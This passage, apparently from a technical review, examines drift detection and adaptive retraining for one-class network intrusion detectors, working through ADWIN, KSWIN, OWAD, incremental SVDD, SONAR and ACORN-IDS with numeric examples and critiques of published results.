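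This threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values is likely to be from its expected value. The inequality ignores variance, so the rule is very cautious when errors are rare. Bifet and Gavaldà also gave a version that uses the variance, which would need only 96 errors in the same example. Both versions assume independent events, but network flows come in bursts, so the actual rate of false signals can be higher than the theoretical rate.

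### Why missed zero-days barely move the error rate

Suppose one flow in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector that used to catch every attack now misses them all. Its error rate rises by 0.0001, far below ADWIN's threshold of 0.12 in the example. A rise in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.01% would raise the error rate by almost the same amount.

A longer window lowers the threshold, but far too slowly. To detect a change of 0.0001, the basic rule needs about 3 billion flows in each half of the window. The variance version needs about 100 million per half if the detector's false-alarm rate is 1%. On a network with a million flows a day, even the variance version needs more than three months of traffic before the failure and the same amount after it.

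Monitoring only the errors on attacks would avoid this dilution. With 1,000 labelled attacks in each half, a fall in recall from 90% to 70% would easily cross the threshold. But the labels cover only attacks that somebody has identified. If the detector misses a zero-day and nobody else notices it, the flow counts as normal traffic that was correctly accepted, so the measured error rate doesn't rise.

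Khan and Sadaoui tested 15 drift detectors on six artificial streams and two real ones. One of the real streams was a sample of 28,303 flows from CICIDS2017, half of them attacks, so missing every attack would raise the error rate by 0.5. The detectors' rankings also changed between streams. Among five detectors that monitor the error rate like a measurement on a production line, FTDD had the best average on artificial streams with sudden drift and the worst on the real streams.

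False alarms are much easier to monitor. In the earlier one-feature example, moving the mean of normal traffic by one standard deviation raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5.8%. The basic ADWIN rule would detect this change with about 7,600 normal flows in each half of its window, which a busy network produces in minutes. It would also need almost no labels, because when attacks are rare, almost every alarm is false and the share of flows flagged is close to the false-alarm rate. An operator can therefore feed ADWIN a 1 for each alarm and a 0 for every other flow, so that it monitors scores instead of errors.

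### Comparing two windows of traffic

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two sets of numbers, such as the durations of last month's flows and this week's. For each value x, it finds the share of each set that is no greater than x. The test statistic is the largest gap between those shares. KSWIN, a drift detector based on this test, reports drift when the gap exceeds

√( −ln(α) / n )

where n is the number of values in each window and α is the accepted risk of a false signal. With 1,000 values in each window and α = 0.05, the limit is 0.055. Moving the mean of a bell-shaped feature by one standard deviation produces a gap of 0.38, so the test would detect it easily.

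The test can also be too sensitive. In the same example, a move of 0.14 standard deviations reaches the limit, although it raises the false-alarm rate only from 1% to about 1.1%. With a million flows in each window, a move of less than 0.005 standard deviations is enough. At that scale the test will report drift nearly all the time, because a network's traffic is never exactly the same from one week to the next. A small p-value is evidence that something changed, but only weak evidence that the detector needs retraining.

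*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) attributes false alarms in drift detection to tests that ignore the classifier. Its method, MD3, counts the events that fall where the classifier is uncertain, and treats a change in that number as drift. On six datasets with artificial drift and four from cybersecurity, MD3 gave significantly fewer false alarms than tests on the features, and performed about as well as a drift detector that used fully labeled data.

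Testing many features separately also produces false signals. With 43 independent features, running a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each at α = 0.05 gives an 89% chance of at least one. A stricter α fixes that, but separate tests still can't detect a change in how features combine. Suppose half of all flows are uploads, all sent at night, and the rest are sent during the day. If the two swap times, half of all flows are still uploads and half still occur at night, so testing each feature separately shows no change.

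Dasu, Krishnan and colleagues, in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Detecting Changes in Multi-Dimensional Data Streams*, compare all the features together. Their kdq-tree divides the data into cells by repeatedly halving the range of one feature at a time. It stops dividing a cell that is very small or contains few points. The method then measures the difference between the old and new windows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If a cell holds a share p of the old data and q of the new, the divergence is the sum over all cells of

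p × ln(p/q)

The divergence is zero when old and new traffic have the same share of flows in each cell. With two cells, one for UDP flows and one for everything else, a rise in UDP from 1% to 2% gives a divergence of 0.003. A rise from 1% to 85%, similar to the change in the Kyoto data, gives 1.82. Resampling the data shows how large a divergence chance alone would produce.

Even a tree can't split the data finely on all 43 features. With 100,000 flows and about 100 in each cell, there are roughly 1,000 cells. Each results from about ten halvings, so at least 33 features play no part in defining a typical cell. Han and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the distributions of a model's scores, which reduce each event to one number. However, the test can't distinguish two very different kinds of traffic that have the same score.

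### A one-class SVM as a drift detector

A one-class SVM can also be used to test for drift. The One-Class Drift Detector (OCDD), as described in *SUDS* (2024), treats one window of data as the current distribution, counts later points that fall outside it, and signals drift when the count reaches a threshold. If 1% of normal flows usually fall outside the boundary, a window of 1,000 flows should contain about ten outliers. In the one-feature example, moving the mean by two standard deviations would raise that number to about 280.

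This statistic responds mainly to changes that cause false alarms. It would not respond to the tiny shift that a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can find in a million flows. It can also miss a change in which old behaviour disappears. After the remote-desktop ban in the earlier example, the company's remaining normal traffic still lies within the old boundary, so the number of outliers doesn't rise and the detector keeps accepting remote-desktop sessions.

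*SUDS* adds a way to choose data for retraining a classifier. After a drift signal, it trains a second one-class SVM on the new data and selects the points that the old SVM rejects and the new one accepts. This gives the classifier a consistent set of examples of the new behaviour. But it could also select traffic from a large attack. For example, a port scan may produce thousands of similar flows that lie outside the old boundary and form a dense region inside the new one.

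### Retraining on a schedule or on a signal

In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) measured how much retraining a drift detector can save. They used 23,190 samples from five families of malicious Android apps, dated between 2005 and 2020. In each test, a classifier had to distinguish samples of one family, supplied in date order, from a fixed set of samples of another. They split the date-ordered samples into batches of 50, with 30 for training and 20 for testing.

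The study compared a classifier trained once on the first batch, one retrained on every batch, and one retrained only after a drift signal. The signal came from a one-class SVM trained on one batch, using its ratio of outliers to inliers. If the ratio on a later batch differed by more than a threshold, this counted as drift and triggered retraining of the SVM. The study also tested two other drift detectors. One tracks how cleanly k-means separates each successive batch into clusters. The other, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), measures the distance between the average positions of two batches in a kernel's feature space.

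The table gives the average results for a neural network over 20 pairs of families.

| When the classifier was retrained | Accuracy | Retraining saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | all |
| Every batch | 96.7% | none |
| On a one-class SVM signal | 94.9% | over 65% |
| On a k-means signal | 94.8% | over 58% |
| On an MMD signal | 93.8% | over 69% |

Retraining only when the one-class SVM detected drift kept most of the benefit of constant retraining while using about a third of the resources. The SVM was also the fastest of the three drift detectors, partly because it needed retraining only after drift. Berruz Chungata and colleagues thought they were the first to use a one-class SVM to detect drift, but OCDD had done so earlier.

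The study doesn't show how much the timing of the retraining mattered. Retraining on every third batch would save about as much work, but the researchers didn't test that schedule, so some of the 94.9% could be due to retraining fairly often, whatever the trigger.

The small differences between the drift detectors are also weak evidence for ranking them. The researchers tried 540 combinations of settings for the one-class SVM, 240 for k-means and 100 for MMD, then chose among those with the best trade-offs between accuracy and savings. They also tuned the classifiers on the test samples, and describe the results as an upper bound on performance. All the samples were malware, so the experiment didn't measure false alarms on harmless software or network traffic. The researchers also assumed that correct labels for a new batch were available immediately.

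### How OWAD works

OWAD, a method from Han and colleagues, tests for drift and includes a procedure for updating the detector. It works with neural-network detectors trained only on normal data. The operator must supply old samples known to be normal and new unlabeled samples, which may include attacks.

OWAD first calibrates the detector's scores by replacing each one with its approximate percentile among the old normal samples. In an example from Han and colleagues, scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 become 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. Raw scores often bunch together, with nearly all normal events scoring between 0.9 and 1.0, for instance. Calibration spreads the old scores evenly between 0 and 1, which makes a later change easier to see. It keeps the scores in the same order, so the same events still look most unusual. When Han and colleagues compared Kyoto traffic from 2011 and 2012, the test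 did not detect the shift with raw scores (p = 0.13) but did with calibrated ones (p = 0.00).

The test sorts the calibrated scores into five bins and computes the KL divergence between the old and new proportions in each bin. It then pools the two sets of scores, splits them again at random and recomputes the divergence, usually 1,000 times. The p-value is roughly the fraction of random splits that produce a divergence at least as large as the original one. OWAD reports a shift if the p-value is below 0.05. When nothing has changed, about one check in twenty will still report a shift at that threshold.

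Once the test finds a shift, OWAD chooses which new samples people should label. It gives every old and new sample a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimise the sum of three terms:

- the KL divergence between the scores of all the new samples and the scores of the weighted mixture
- a penalty for discarding old samples or selecting new ones
- a penalty for weights in the middle of the range, which pushes each towards 0 or 1

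The mixture of old and new samples should match the new distribution while reusing as many old samples as possible. If a new backup program accounts for 10% of traffic and nothing else has changed, the old samples can represent the other 90%. The analyst needs to label only some of the backups, if their scores differ from those of older traffic. OWAD also selects any new sample with a score outside the old range. The analyst removes any attacks from the selected samples, and the rest become training data.

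The last step updates the neural network while limiting catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning when a model trains on new data. If θᵢ is a parameter of the network before the update and θᵢ* is its value afterwards, OWAD minimises

ordinary training loss + λ Σ Ωᵢ(θᵢ* − θᵢ)²

Ωᵢ measures how strongly the network's output on old samples depends on parameter i. The larger Ωᵢ is, the larger the penalty for changing that parameter. OWAD multiplies each old sample's contribution to Ωᵢ by the weight from the previous step, which preserves what the network learned from samples that still represent normal behaviour. Parameters that matter only for outdated samples can change freely.

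Han and colleagues tested OWAD on the Kyoto data with KitNET, a detector made of several small autoencoders. They trained KitNET on normal traffic from 2007 and updated it once, in 2011, with labels for up to 30% of a sample from that year. The table compares full OWAD with simpler ways of using the same number of labels.

| Update in 2011 | AUC in 2011 | AUC in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, with labels for samples near the threshold | 85% | 72% |
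| Retraining, with labels for OWAD's chosen samples | 87% | 74% |
| UNLEARN, an earlier method that protects all old learning, with OWAD's chosen samples | 84% | 52% |
| Full OWAD | 88% | 75% |

OWAD raised the 2013 AUC by 22 percentage points over a detector with no update. Ordinary retraining achieved most of that gain, so OWAD's sample selection and protection of old learning added only about three points on this data. UNLEARN did much worse in 2013, probably because it also protected what the network had learned from outdated traffic.

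In logs from a BlueGene/L supercomputer, one early OWAD update cut false alarms in a later test from 6,585 to 2,519, but reduced missed anomalies only from 39 to 35. Han and colleagues acknowledge that OWAD is better at reducing false alarms than at finding missed anomalies.

### The power-grid test

The power-grid logs mentioned earlier came from a trial of OWAD. Han and colleagues collected tens of millions of log entries from more than 20 devices over 18 weeks, from October 2021 to February 2022. The detector on each device was DeepLog, which learns to predict the next log entry and raises an alarm when it had assigned the actual entry a low probability. An analyst checked the alarms. The researchers tested for shift in weeks 9 and 18 and reported results for three representative devices. The table gives the number of false alarms in each week.

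| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, no update | Week 18, after an update in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | no update needed |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

OWAD found a shift on devices B and C in both weeks, with p-values that rounded to zero. The update in week 9 cut false alarms in week 18 by 91% on device B and 97% on device C. Device C had changed suddenly and then stayed much the same. Device B changed gradually, so its normal behaviour had probably shifted again by week 18, when it still had more than three times as many false alarms as in week 1.

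On device A, the test found no significant shift in week 18 (p = 0.257), although false alarms had risen from 14 to 79 a week. Each device produced tens of thousands of log entries a week on average, so 65 extra alarms would barely affect the test's five bins, which cover the whole range of scores. An analyst would notice the extra alarms, so an operator should monitor the number of alarms as well as the shift test.

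The trial couldn't measure missed attacks, because nobody knew which attacks, if any, had taken place. Fewer false alarms are good evidence that the detector learned the new normal behaviour, but they don't rule out that it also became more likely to miss intrusions.

### The cost and delay of labels

OWAD needs far fewer labels than a method that follows the error rate, but it still needs some. In the power-grid trial, it selected about 200 log entries on one device, and an operator took about half an hour to label and explain them. That is about nine seconds per entry, partly because some were identical. For the Kyoto data, Han and colleagues found that labelling 10% of the new sample, or 5,000 flows, once a year was enough.

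Labelling those 5,000 flows would take 12.5 hours at nine seconds each, or 417 hours at five minutes each, which is more realistic if the analyst has to find out which program made a connection and who authorised it. Labelling every flow to get a complete error rate is not feasible. On a network with a million flows a day, labelling would take 2,500 hours of work per day even at nine seconds per flow.

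Updating a detector with too few labelled samples, or the wrong ones, can make it worse. With labels for 5%, 20% or 40% of the new Kyoto sample, the original UNLEARN method performed worse than a detector that was not updated. It learned from individual mistakes, which Han and colleagues think represented the new distribution poorly.

Labels also take time to arrive. An error-based drift detector can't react until someone has found enough mistakes, by which time the model has already been giving bad results. A test on scores can react sooner, but its operator still has to choose when to run it. In the power-grid trial, checks were nine weeks apart because those systems were fairly stable. Han and colleagues recommend additional checks at suspicious times, such as after a system update. They also found that updating the detector earlier generally gave better results later on, probably because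 it had less change to adapt to.

Labels for zero-day attacks can take much longer to arrive, and the first label may be wrong. In the 2025 attacks on Oracle's E-Business Suite, about seven weeks passed between the first known exploitation and the extortion emails. An analyst who reviewed one of the attackers' connections during that time might well have marked it as normal. Updating the detector with that label would have trained it to accept similar connections.

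## Updating the boundary as traffic arrives

OWAD updates a detector only after a test finds a shift and an analyst has labelled some samples. Other methods update on a schedule or after every flow, mostly without anyone checking the new traffic. These methods differ in how much work each new flow takes and how quickly old traffic stops affecting the boundary.

### Periodic retraining and sliding windows

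The simplest method is to train a new detector at regular intervals on the traffic that has arrived since the last training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *A Framework for Adaptive Anomaly Detection Based on Support Vector Data Description*, using KDD'99, an old benchmark of network connections. They kept attacks to about 1% of the data and retrained an SVDD detector every 20,000 connections. By the end of the stream, the false-alarm rate was 4.45%, compared with 13.43% for a detector trained once. But the retrained detector caught only 89.27% of attacks, compared with 92.35% for the one trained once.

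The operator can refit the boundary on a sliding window of the latest n flows, dropping the oldest flows as new ones arrive. By the ν-property, at most νn flows in the window can lie outside the refitted boundary of a one-class SVM, which limits how long it can keep rejecting a new activity. With n = 100,000 and ν = 0.01, the boundary must accept some flows from a new backup program once the window contains more than 1,000 of them. With a window of 10 million flows, that might not happen until the window contains more than 100,000 flows from the program.

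A short window therefore ends false alarms sooner but also loses rare behaviour sooner. On a network with a million flows a day, a window of 100,000 flows covers less than two and a half hours, so by evening it would no longer contain the previous night's backup. A window of 30 million flows would cover a month, but training time grows with at least the square of the number of flows, so frequent refitting would be impractical.

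### Exact incremental updates

Tax and Laskov (2003), in *Online SVM learning*, avoided full refits by extending a method for adding single examples to an SVM so that it also worked for SVDD. They tested it on recordings of brain activity and on handwritten digits. Laskov, Gehl and colleagues (2006), in *Incremental Support Vector Learning*, describe the procedure in detail:

1. The new flow starts with a weight of 0. If it lies inside the boundary, the solution is already correct and nothing changes.
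2. If it lies outside, the algorithm raises its weight. It also adjusts the weights of the flows on the boundary so that they stay there and all the weights still sum to 1.
3. At some point another flow changes status, for example because its weight reaches 0 or the upper limit. The algorithm records the change, recalculates the adjustments and continues.
4. It stops when the new flow lies on the boundary or has the full weight.

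Running the steps in reverse until a flow's weight is 0 removes that flow and gives the same boundary as full retraining.

Each round of steps 2 and 3 takes time proportional to the square of the number of flows learned so far, and one new flow may need many rounds. Laskov and colleagues made their program 5 to 20 times faster by reorganising how it stored its tables. With a Gaussian kernel, the program still ran out of memory, at about 3 gigabytes, after about 28,000 examples. A network with a million flows a day produces that many flows in 40 minutes.

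To limit memory, they suggest storing a fixed number of examples and dropping the least relevant one, judged by its weight, when a new one arrives. This worked fairly well for classifying handwritten digits, where storing as little as 2% of the training images caused only a modest loss of accuracy. It suits a one-class detector less well when normal traffic drifts, because the old flows end up outside the boundary with the maximum weight and would be dropped last. Dropping the oldest flow instead would let the boundary follow the traffic.

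In *Adaptive SVDD-based Learning for False Alarm Reduction in Intrusion Detection*, Kenaza, Labed and colleagues combined the incremental SVDD with an analyst's feedback. After each of 16 rounds, they added the false alarms to the training set as normal examples and the confirmed attacks as examples to keep outside the boundary. The false-alarm rate was 20%, compared with 33% without feedback, and detection stayed at 78%. However, they drew each round's data at random from the same simulated traffic, so there was no drift to follow, and the gain probably came from having more training data.

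An approximation that needs less computation keeps only the support vectors and retrains on those plus any new example that the current boundary misclassifies. Zhang and Shen (2004), in *Online Training of SVMs for Real-time Intrusion Detection*, applied this to records of programs running on one computer. Their one-class SVM detected 86.67% of attacks with under 1% false alarms, compared with 83.33% for ordinary training, and needed 30 support vectors instead of 37. They recommended periodic retraining to handle drift but did not test it.

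### The gradient update

Stochastic gradient descent makes a small correction to the boundary after each flow, then discards the flow. *Online Learning with Kernels*, by Kivinen, Smola and Williamson, derives such an update for novelty detection and names network intrusion detection as a use. The version below follows Suk and Kpotufe.

In the one-class SVM's primal problem, the slack of a flow x is max(0, ρ − ⟨w, φ(x)⟩). Multiplying the whole problem by ν doesn't change its solution, and the quantity to minimise becomes the average over all flows of

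½ν‖w‖² − νρ + max(0, ρ − ⟨w, φ(x)⟩)

For a flow outside the boundary, the derivative of this expression is νw − φ(x) with respect to w and 1 − ν with respect to ρ. For a flow inside, the last term is zero and the derivatives are νw and −ν. The update moves w and ρ a small distance against these derivatives, with the step size η setting the distance:

| Position of the new flow | New w | New ρ |
|---|---|---|
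| Outside the boundary | (1 − ην)w + ηφ(x) | ρ + η(ν − 1) |
| Inside the boundary | (1 − ην)w | ρ + ην |

So each update shrinks w by the factor 1 − ην and, if the flow was flagged, adds that flow to w with weight η. The offset ρ falls after a flagged flow and rises after an accepted one.

For example, let η = 0.01, ν = 0.05 and ρ = 0.6. A flow that scores 0.5 is outside the boundary. The update lowers ρ to 0.5905, and an identical flow would now score 0.9995 × 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.50975, which is closer to the new threshold. If the flow had scored 0.7 instead, ρ would have risen to 0.6005.

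### Why the flagged share tends to ν

In this example, a flagged flow lowers ρ by 0.0095 and an accepted flow raises it by 0.0005. Nineteen accepted flows cancel one flagged flow, so ρ is stable only when one flow in 20 is flagged, which is the 5% set by ν.

More generally, if the detector flags m of T flows, the total change in ρ is η(νT − m). Rearranging gives

m = νT − (change in ρ)/η

The offset ρ can't move far. With a Gaussian kernel no score is negative, so if ρ fell below 0, the detector would flag nothing and ρ would rise. If ρ exceeded every score, the detector would flag everything and ρ would fall. When the flagged share is near ν, the weights in w sum to about 1, so scores are at most about 1. Over any period in which ρ starts and ends between 0 and 1, the number of alarms therefore differs from νT by at most 1/η. In the example this limit is 100, so the detector would flag between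 49,900 and 50,100 of a million flows.

This argument holds whether the flows outside the boundary are benign or malicious, so ν controls the number of alarms but not the share of them that are true. On a network without attacks, the detector still flags 5% of flows, and all of those alarms are false. If a flood of malicious requests makes up half of the traffic for long enough, the detector still flags only about 5% of all flows, so it must accept at least nine-tenths of the flood.

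An operator who wants fewer alarms can choose a smaller ν or raise alarms only for flows that score well below ρ. With the second option, the alarm rate is no longer fixed, because the updates control only how many flows fall below ρ.

### How long old flows count

After k further flows, the weight of a flagged flow has shrunk from η to η(1 − ην)^k, or roughly ηe^(−ηνk). The detector's memory lasts about 1/(ην) flows, after which the weight has fallen to 37% of its original value. With η = 0.01 and ν = 0.05, that is 2,000 flows, or less than three minutes on a network with a million flows a day.

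To extend the memory to a week, or 7 million flows, η would have to be about 0.0000029. Even then, a monthly backup would retain only about 1.4% of its weight by the next month. The boundary would also adapt much more slowly. Suppose ρ = 0.5 and a new program starts producing identical flows with a similarity of 0 to everything before them. Each flow raises the score of the next by about η and lowers ρ by almost as much, so the gap between them closes by nearly 2η per flow. The detector accepts the program after 26 flows with η = 0.01, but only after about 90,000 with the smaller η. The same figures apply to a port scan that sends identical flows.

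Many uses of gradient descent reduce the step size over time, often to 1/t for the t-th example, so that the solution settles. This is useful if traffic never changes, but it gradually stops the detector from tracking changes. For the detector to catch up, the program in the example would need to produce about 29% as many flows as the detector had already seen. After a year of operation, that would be about three and a half months of traffic, even if the program produced every flow on the network. If the steps shrink faster than 1/t, for example as 1/t², ρ can move only a limited total distance, and the detector may never catch up. A detector meant to follow changing traffic needs a constant step size or occasional restarts.

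### Storing w with random features

With a Gaussian kernel, a computer can't store w directly. Kivinen and colleagues store the flagged flows and their weights instead, and drop a flow once its weight is negligible. If the cutoff is 1% of the original weight, then with η = 0.01 and ν = 0.05 a flagged flow is kept until about 9,200 more flows have arrived. One flow in 20 is flagged, so the detector stores about 460. With a memory of a week, the same cutoff would require about 1.6 million stored flows, and the detector would have to compare each new flow with all of them to score it.

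Suk and Kpotufe avoid this with the random Fourier features described earlier, the sines and cosines of ω·x for d random vectors ω. The method works because of the identity

sin a sin b + cos a cos b = cos(a − b)

With a = ω·x and b = ω·y, the product of two flows' features depends only on the difference between the flows, x − y. If each coordinate of ω comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2γ, the average of cos(ω·(x − y)) over ω is exactly exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), the Gaussian kernel.

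For two unrelated flows, whose true similarity is near 0, the typical error with d random vectors is 1/√(2d). The formula Suk and Kpotufe used in their experiments would give about 1,800 random vectors for flows with 43 features, and so a typical error of 0.017. Accepting this error keeps w at a fixed length of 3,600 numbers.

The table compares the four ways of updating a one-class SVM or SVDD.

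| Method | What it stores | Work for each new flow | How old flows lose influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic retraining | Flows since the last training | None until the next full training | All at once, at the next training |
| Sliding window | The latest n flows | A refit whenever the window moves | Completely, after n newer flows |
| Exact incremental update | The chosen flows and their similarities | Nothing, or rounds that each take time proportional to the square of the number of flows | When the operator removes them |
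| Gradient update with random features | w and ρ | Proportional to d | Gradually, over about 1/(ην) flows |

### Restarting after a change

Suk and Kpotufe's own variant, SONAR, multiplies both w and ρ by 1 − η at every step. With η = 1/t, ρ equals ν minus the share of flows flagged so far, so the detector has flagged less than a share ν of flows whenever ρ is positive. But all flagged flows carry the same weight, however old they are.

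Letting old flows influence the boundary can help if the change is mild. In one simulation, normal data formed two clusters whose spread halved midway. SONAR kept its false alarms low without a restart, while a restarted copy took longer to learn a tight boundary. If the change is large, though, the old flows keep the boundary in the wrong place.

SONARC adds restarts to SONAR. It runs extra copies of SONAR that start afresh at intervals of 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the length of the stream. If the main copy's w and ρ differ from those of a fresher copy by more than chance would explain, SONARC restarts the whole procedure. It therefore responds to changes in traffic only when they change the boundary. In a simulation with nine sudden changes, it detected 8.85 on average and had nearly as few false alarms as a version that was given the times of the changes in advance. In another simulation,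 normal data shifted within the same disc, and SONARC did not restart. A standard change detector did trigger a restart, so SONAR had to relearn a boundary that was still adequate.

The evidence from real data is much weaker. On sensor readings from a water-circulation rig, SONARC's false-alarm rate was 0.07%, well below the target of 0.5%, but it missed 55% of anomalies. Suk and Kpotufe had chosen the restart threshold so that at least one restart would occur. They also left the labelled anomalies out of the updates, which an operator without labels couldn't do. On the same readings, SONAR had an even lower false-alarm rate as the data arrived. But when they applied its final boundary to the whole dataset, it wrongly flagged 38% of normal readings, probably because it had moved with the data and no longer fitted the earlier readings.

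Their only network test used a recording reduced to a single feature. The recording came from IoT-23, a collection of traffic from smart home devices and malware. SONARC never restarted at any threshold, which suggests that the traffic hardly changed. The test therefore doesn't show how well either method follows drift on a network.

### Keeping old models for later use

A restart discards what the detector learned about patterns that may return, such as the summer drop in a university's traffic. *Detecting Zero-Day Attacks under Concept Drift* (De Paola, Drago and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that stores old models instead. It is an autoencoder that trains on one batch of unlabelled traffic at a time, on the assumption that attacks are too rare to affect it. Its threshold is the mean reconstruction error on that batch plus two standard deviations.

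The system scores each flow on arrival and then stores it. When a batch of a few hundred flows is complete, the KSWIN test compares each feature's values with those in the previous batch. If any feature has changed, all the stored models score the new batch, and KSWIN compares each model's scores with its scores on the batch that trained it. The system reuses a model whose scores have not changed. If there is none, it trains a new one and, if the model store is full, deletes the oldest model.

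De Paola and colleagues tested the system on a modified part of IoT-23 with sudden and recurring changes. They compared it with a model trained once and with a system that retrained after every drift signal.

| Method | False-alarm rate | Missed attacks | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained once | 23.4% | fewer than either method below | 1.00 |
| Retrained after every signal | 8% | 27% | 1.19 |
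| Old models reused where possible | 7% | 15% | 1.14 |

The system reused a stored model 30% of the time. Retraining after every drift signal reduced false alarms nearly as much, so most of that reduction came from adapting at all rather than from reuse. However, retraining every time missed more attacks. De Paola and colleagues attribute the extra missed attacks to false drift signals, which cause needless retraining and reset the threshold. Testing every feature separately makes false signals likely, and reusing a stored model that still fits the traffic can prevent the retraining.

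Both adaptive systems still missed more attacks than the model trained once, as in the KDD'99 test. The results also use the best settings found for each method, which an operator could not identify without labelled attacks. Small batches are another risk. At a million flows a day, a batch of 500 fills in 43 seconds, so one burst of attack traffic could fill a batch and become the training data for a new "normal" model.

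### Replaying old traffic

Replay counters catastrophic forgetting in neural networks by mixing stored examples of old traffic into each new round of training.

ACORN-IDS, from Fuhrman and colleagues, uses replay in two places. At each stage it receives a small set of flows known to be normal and a larger unlabelled stream that includes attacks. It then updates in six steps:

1. It adds flows from a memory of earlier normal traffic to the new set of known normal flows.
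2. It groups the unlabelled flows into clusters with k-means. A cluster counts as normal if it is the nearest one to at least one known normal flow, and as anomalous otherwise. Each flow takes its cluster's label as a "pseudo-label".
3. It adds earlier flows and their pseudo-labels from a second memory.
4. It trains an autoencoder on the combined flows to produce new features.
5. It fits PCA to the new features of the known normal flows alone. A flow's anomaly score is its PCA reconstruction error.
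6. It sets the threshold at the mean plus two standard deviations of the scores of known normal flows held out for this purpose. If those scores were bell-shaped, about 2.3% of normal flows would exceed it.

The autoencoder minimises its own reconstruction error plus a "triplet" loss:

max(0, distance to a flow with the same pseudo-label − distance to a flow with the other pseudo-label + 0.2)

This loss is zero once the flow with the other label is at least 0.2 further away than the flow with the same label. It pulls pseudo-normal flows together and pushes pseudo-anomalous ones away, which should raise the PCA error of attacks.

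The method needs no labelled attacks, but it relies heavily on the known normal flows. If those flows include none from a new backup program, the method treats the program's cluster as anomalous, and training pushes the backups away from normal traffic. If a cluster of attacks contains even one known normal flow, the method treats the whole cluster as normal, and training pulls the attacks toward normal traffic.

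Each memory holds up to 10,000 flows, chosen by reservoir sampling, which gives every flow seen so far an equal chance of being included. After a million flows, that chance is 1%, so the memory will often miss rare behaviour such as a monthly backup. Replay also preserves behaviour that should no longer count as normal, such as remote-desktop sessions from before a company banned them.

### What ACORN-IDS achieved

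Fuhrman and colleagues used five datasets: CICIDS2017, its 2018 successor, UNSW-NB15, and the industrial network datasets X-IIoTID and WUSTL-IIoT. They split WUSTL-IIoT into four stages and the others into five, each with its own attack types. In one scenario only the attacks changed between stages, and in the other normal traffic changed too. After each stage they measured F1 on every stage, including those the model had not yet reached.

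The ACORN-IDS paper reports a 58% improvement in zero-day detection over ADCN, a clustering network that also learns from an unlabelled stream. This matches the attacks-only scenario, where ACORN-IDS averaged an F1 of 52.6% on future stages and ADCN averaged 33.2%. Much of the gap comes from WUSTL-IIoT, on which ADCN scored zero. On the other four datasets, the improvement is 26%. LwF, an autoencoder with clustering and protection against forgetting, averaged 45.0%, so the improvement over it is 17%.

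The comparison with one-class detectors is less favourable. In the second scenario, Fuhrman and colleagues gave each of these detectors the same memory of normal traffic and refitted them after every stage. The table shows F1 on future stages when normal traffic also changes. SLAD is a neural-network detector trained only on normal data.

| Method | X-IIoTID | UNSW-NB15 | CICIDS2017 | CICIDS2018 | WUSTL-IIoT | Average |
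|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACORN-IDS | 63.0% | 67.3% | 28.6% | 45.6% | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| SLAD | 69.7% | 49.8% | 52.5% | 39.4% | 82.1% | 58.7% |
| PCA | 75.0% | 54.7% | 50.3% | 17.1% | 80.7% | 55.6% |
| LwF | 65.7% | 59.4% | 35.9% | 34.5% | 42.0% | 47.5% |
| One-class SVM | 68.2% | 50.7% | 14.8% | 28.3% | 23.3% | 37.1% |
| ADCN | 32.3% | 57.5% | 16.1% | 28.0% | 0.0% | 26.8% |

SLAD's average is slightly higher than ACORN-IDS's, and plain PCA's is slightly lower. These differences are small compared with the variation between datasets, so there is little evidence that the clustering and feature learning detect future attacks better than a simple detector refitted with replay. The one-class SVM did much worse on average, though it beat ACORN-IDS on X-IIoTID. Its settings may have been poor, since it apparently used its own boundary, while the other detectors in the table that needed a threshold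 had theirs set from held-out normal flows.

ACORN-IDS had a clearer advantage on attacks that had already appeared in its unlabelled stream. After the last stage, its average F1 over all stages was 18% higher than that of ICL, the best competitor and also a neural-network detector. This fits the design, because the triplet loss can push an attack away from normal traffic only if the attack is in the stream.

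It also forgot little, with its F1 on earlier stages falling by 0.7 percentage points on the published measure, compared with 3.6 for SLAD and 6.5 for PCA. But the published formula adds up the changes on four earlier stages and divides by ten instead of four, so if the researchers followed it, the average fall per stage was about two and a half times as large.

When Fuhrman and colleagues switched their replay method from reservoir sampling to one that selects which flows to keep and which to discard, the model scored higher on future attacks but forgot more of the earlier ones. Recomputing the pseudo-labels of stored flows at each stage, instead of keeping the original labels, made results much worse.

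Fuhrman and colleagues created artificial changes in normal traffic by dividing each dataset's normal flows into clusters with k-means and assigning one cluster to each stage, regardless of when the flows occurred. In a real network, most old activities continue while new ones appear, and a single activity can change gradually. Splitting the traffic with k-means may also favour ACORN-IDS, which uses k-means to assign its pseudo-labels. Each future stage contains both new attacks and new normal traffic, so a low F1 could mean missed attacks, false alarms or both.

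## Combining a one-class detector with an adaptive classifier

Updating a one-class detector can reduce its false alarms, but it doesn't help detect attacks that resemble normal traffic. A classifier trained on known attacks can catch some of these attacks. In Xu and Liu's tests, the classifiers caught nearly all the port scans that the one-class SVM missed, while the SVM caught most of the unfamiliar Slowhttptest flows that the classifiers missed.

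Many researchers therefore run both a classifier and a one-class detector. The classifier usually checks each flow first and raises an alarm if it labels the flow an attack. The one-class detector then checks the remaining flows and raises an alarm for any that do not resemble normal traffic.

### The combined rates

An attack escapes such a pair only if both stages pass it. Let a₁ and a₂ be the false-alarm rates of the two stages, and r₁ and r₂ their recall on some type of attack. If their errors are independent, then

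combined false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

combined recall = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)

Suppose the classifier has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and catches 10% of unseen attacks, while the one-class detector has a false-alarm rate of 1% and catches 60%. The pair's false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.999 × 0.99 = 1.1%, and its recall on unseen attacks is 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 64%.

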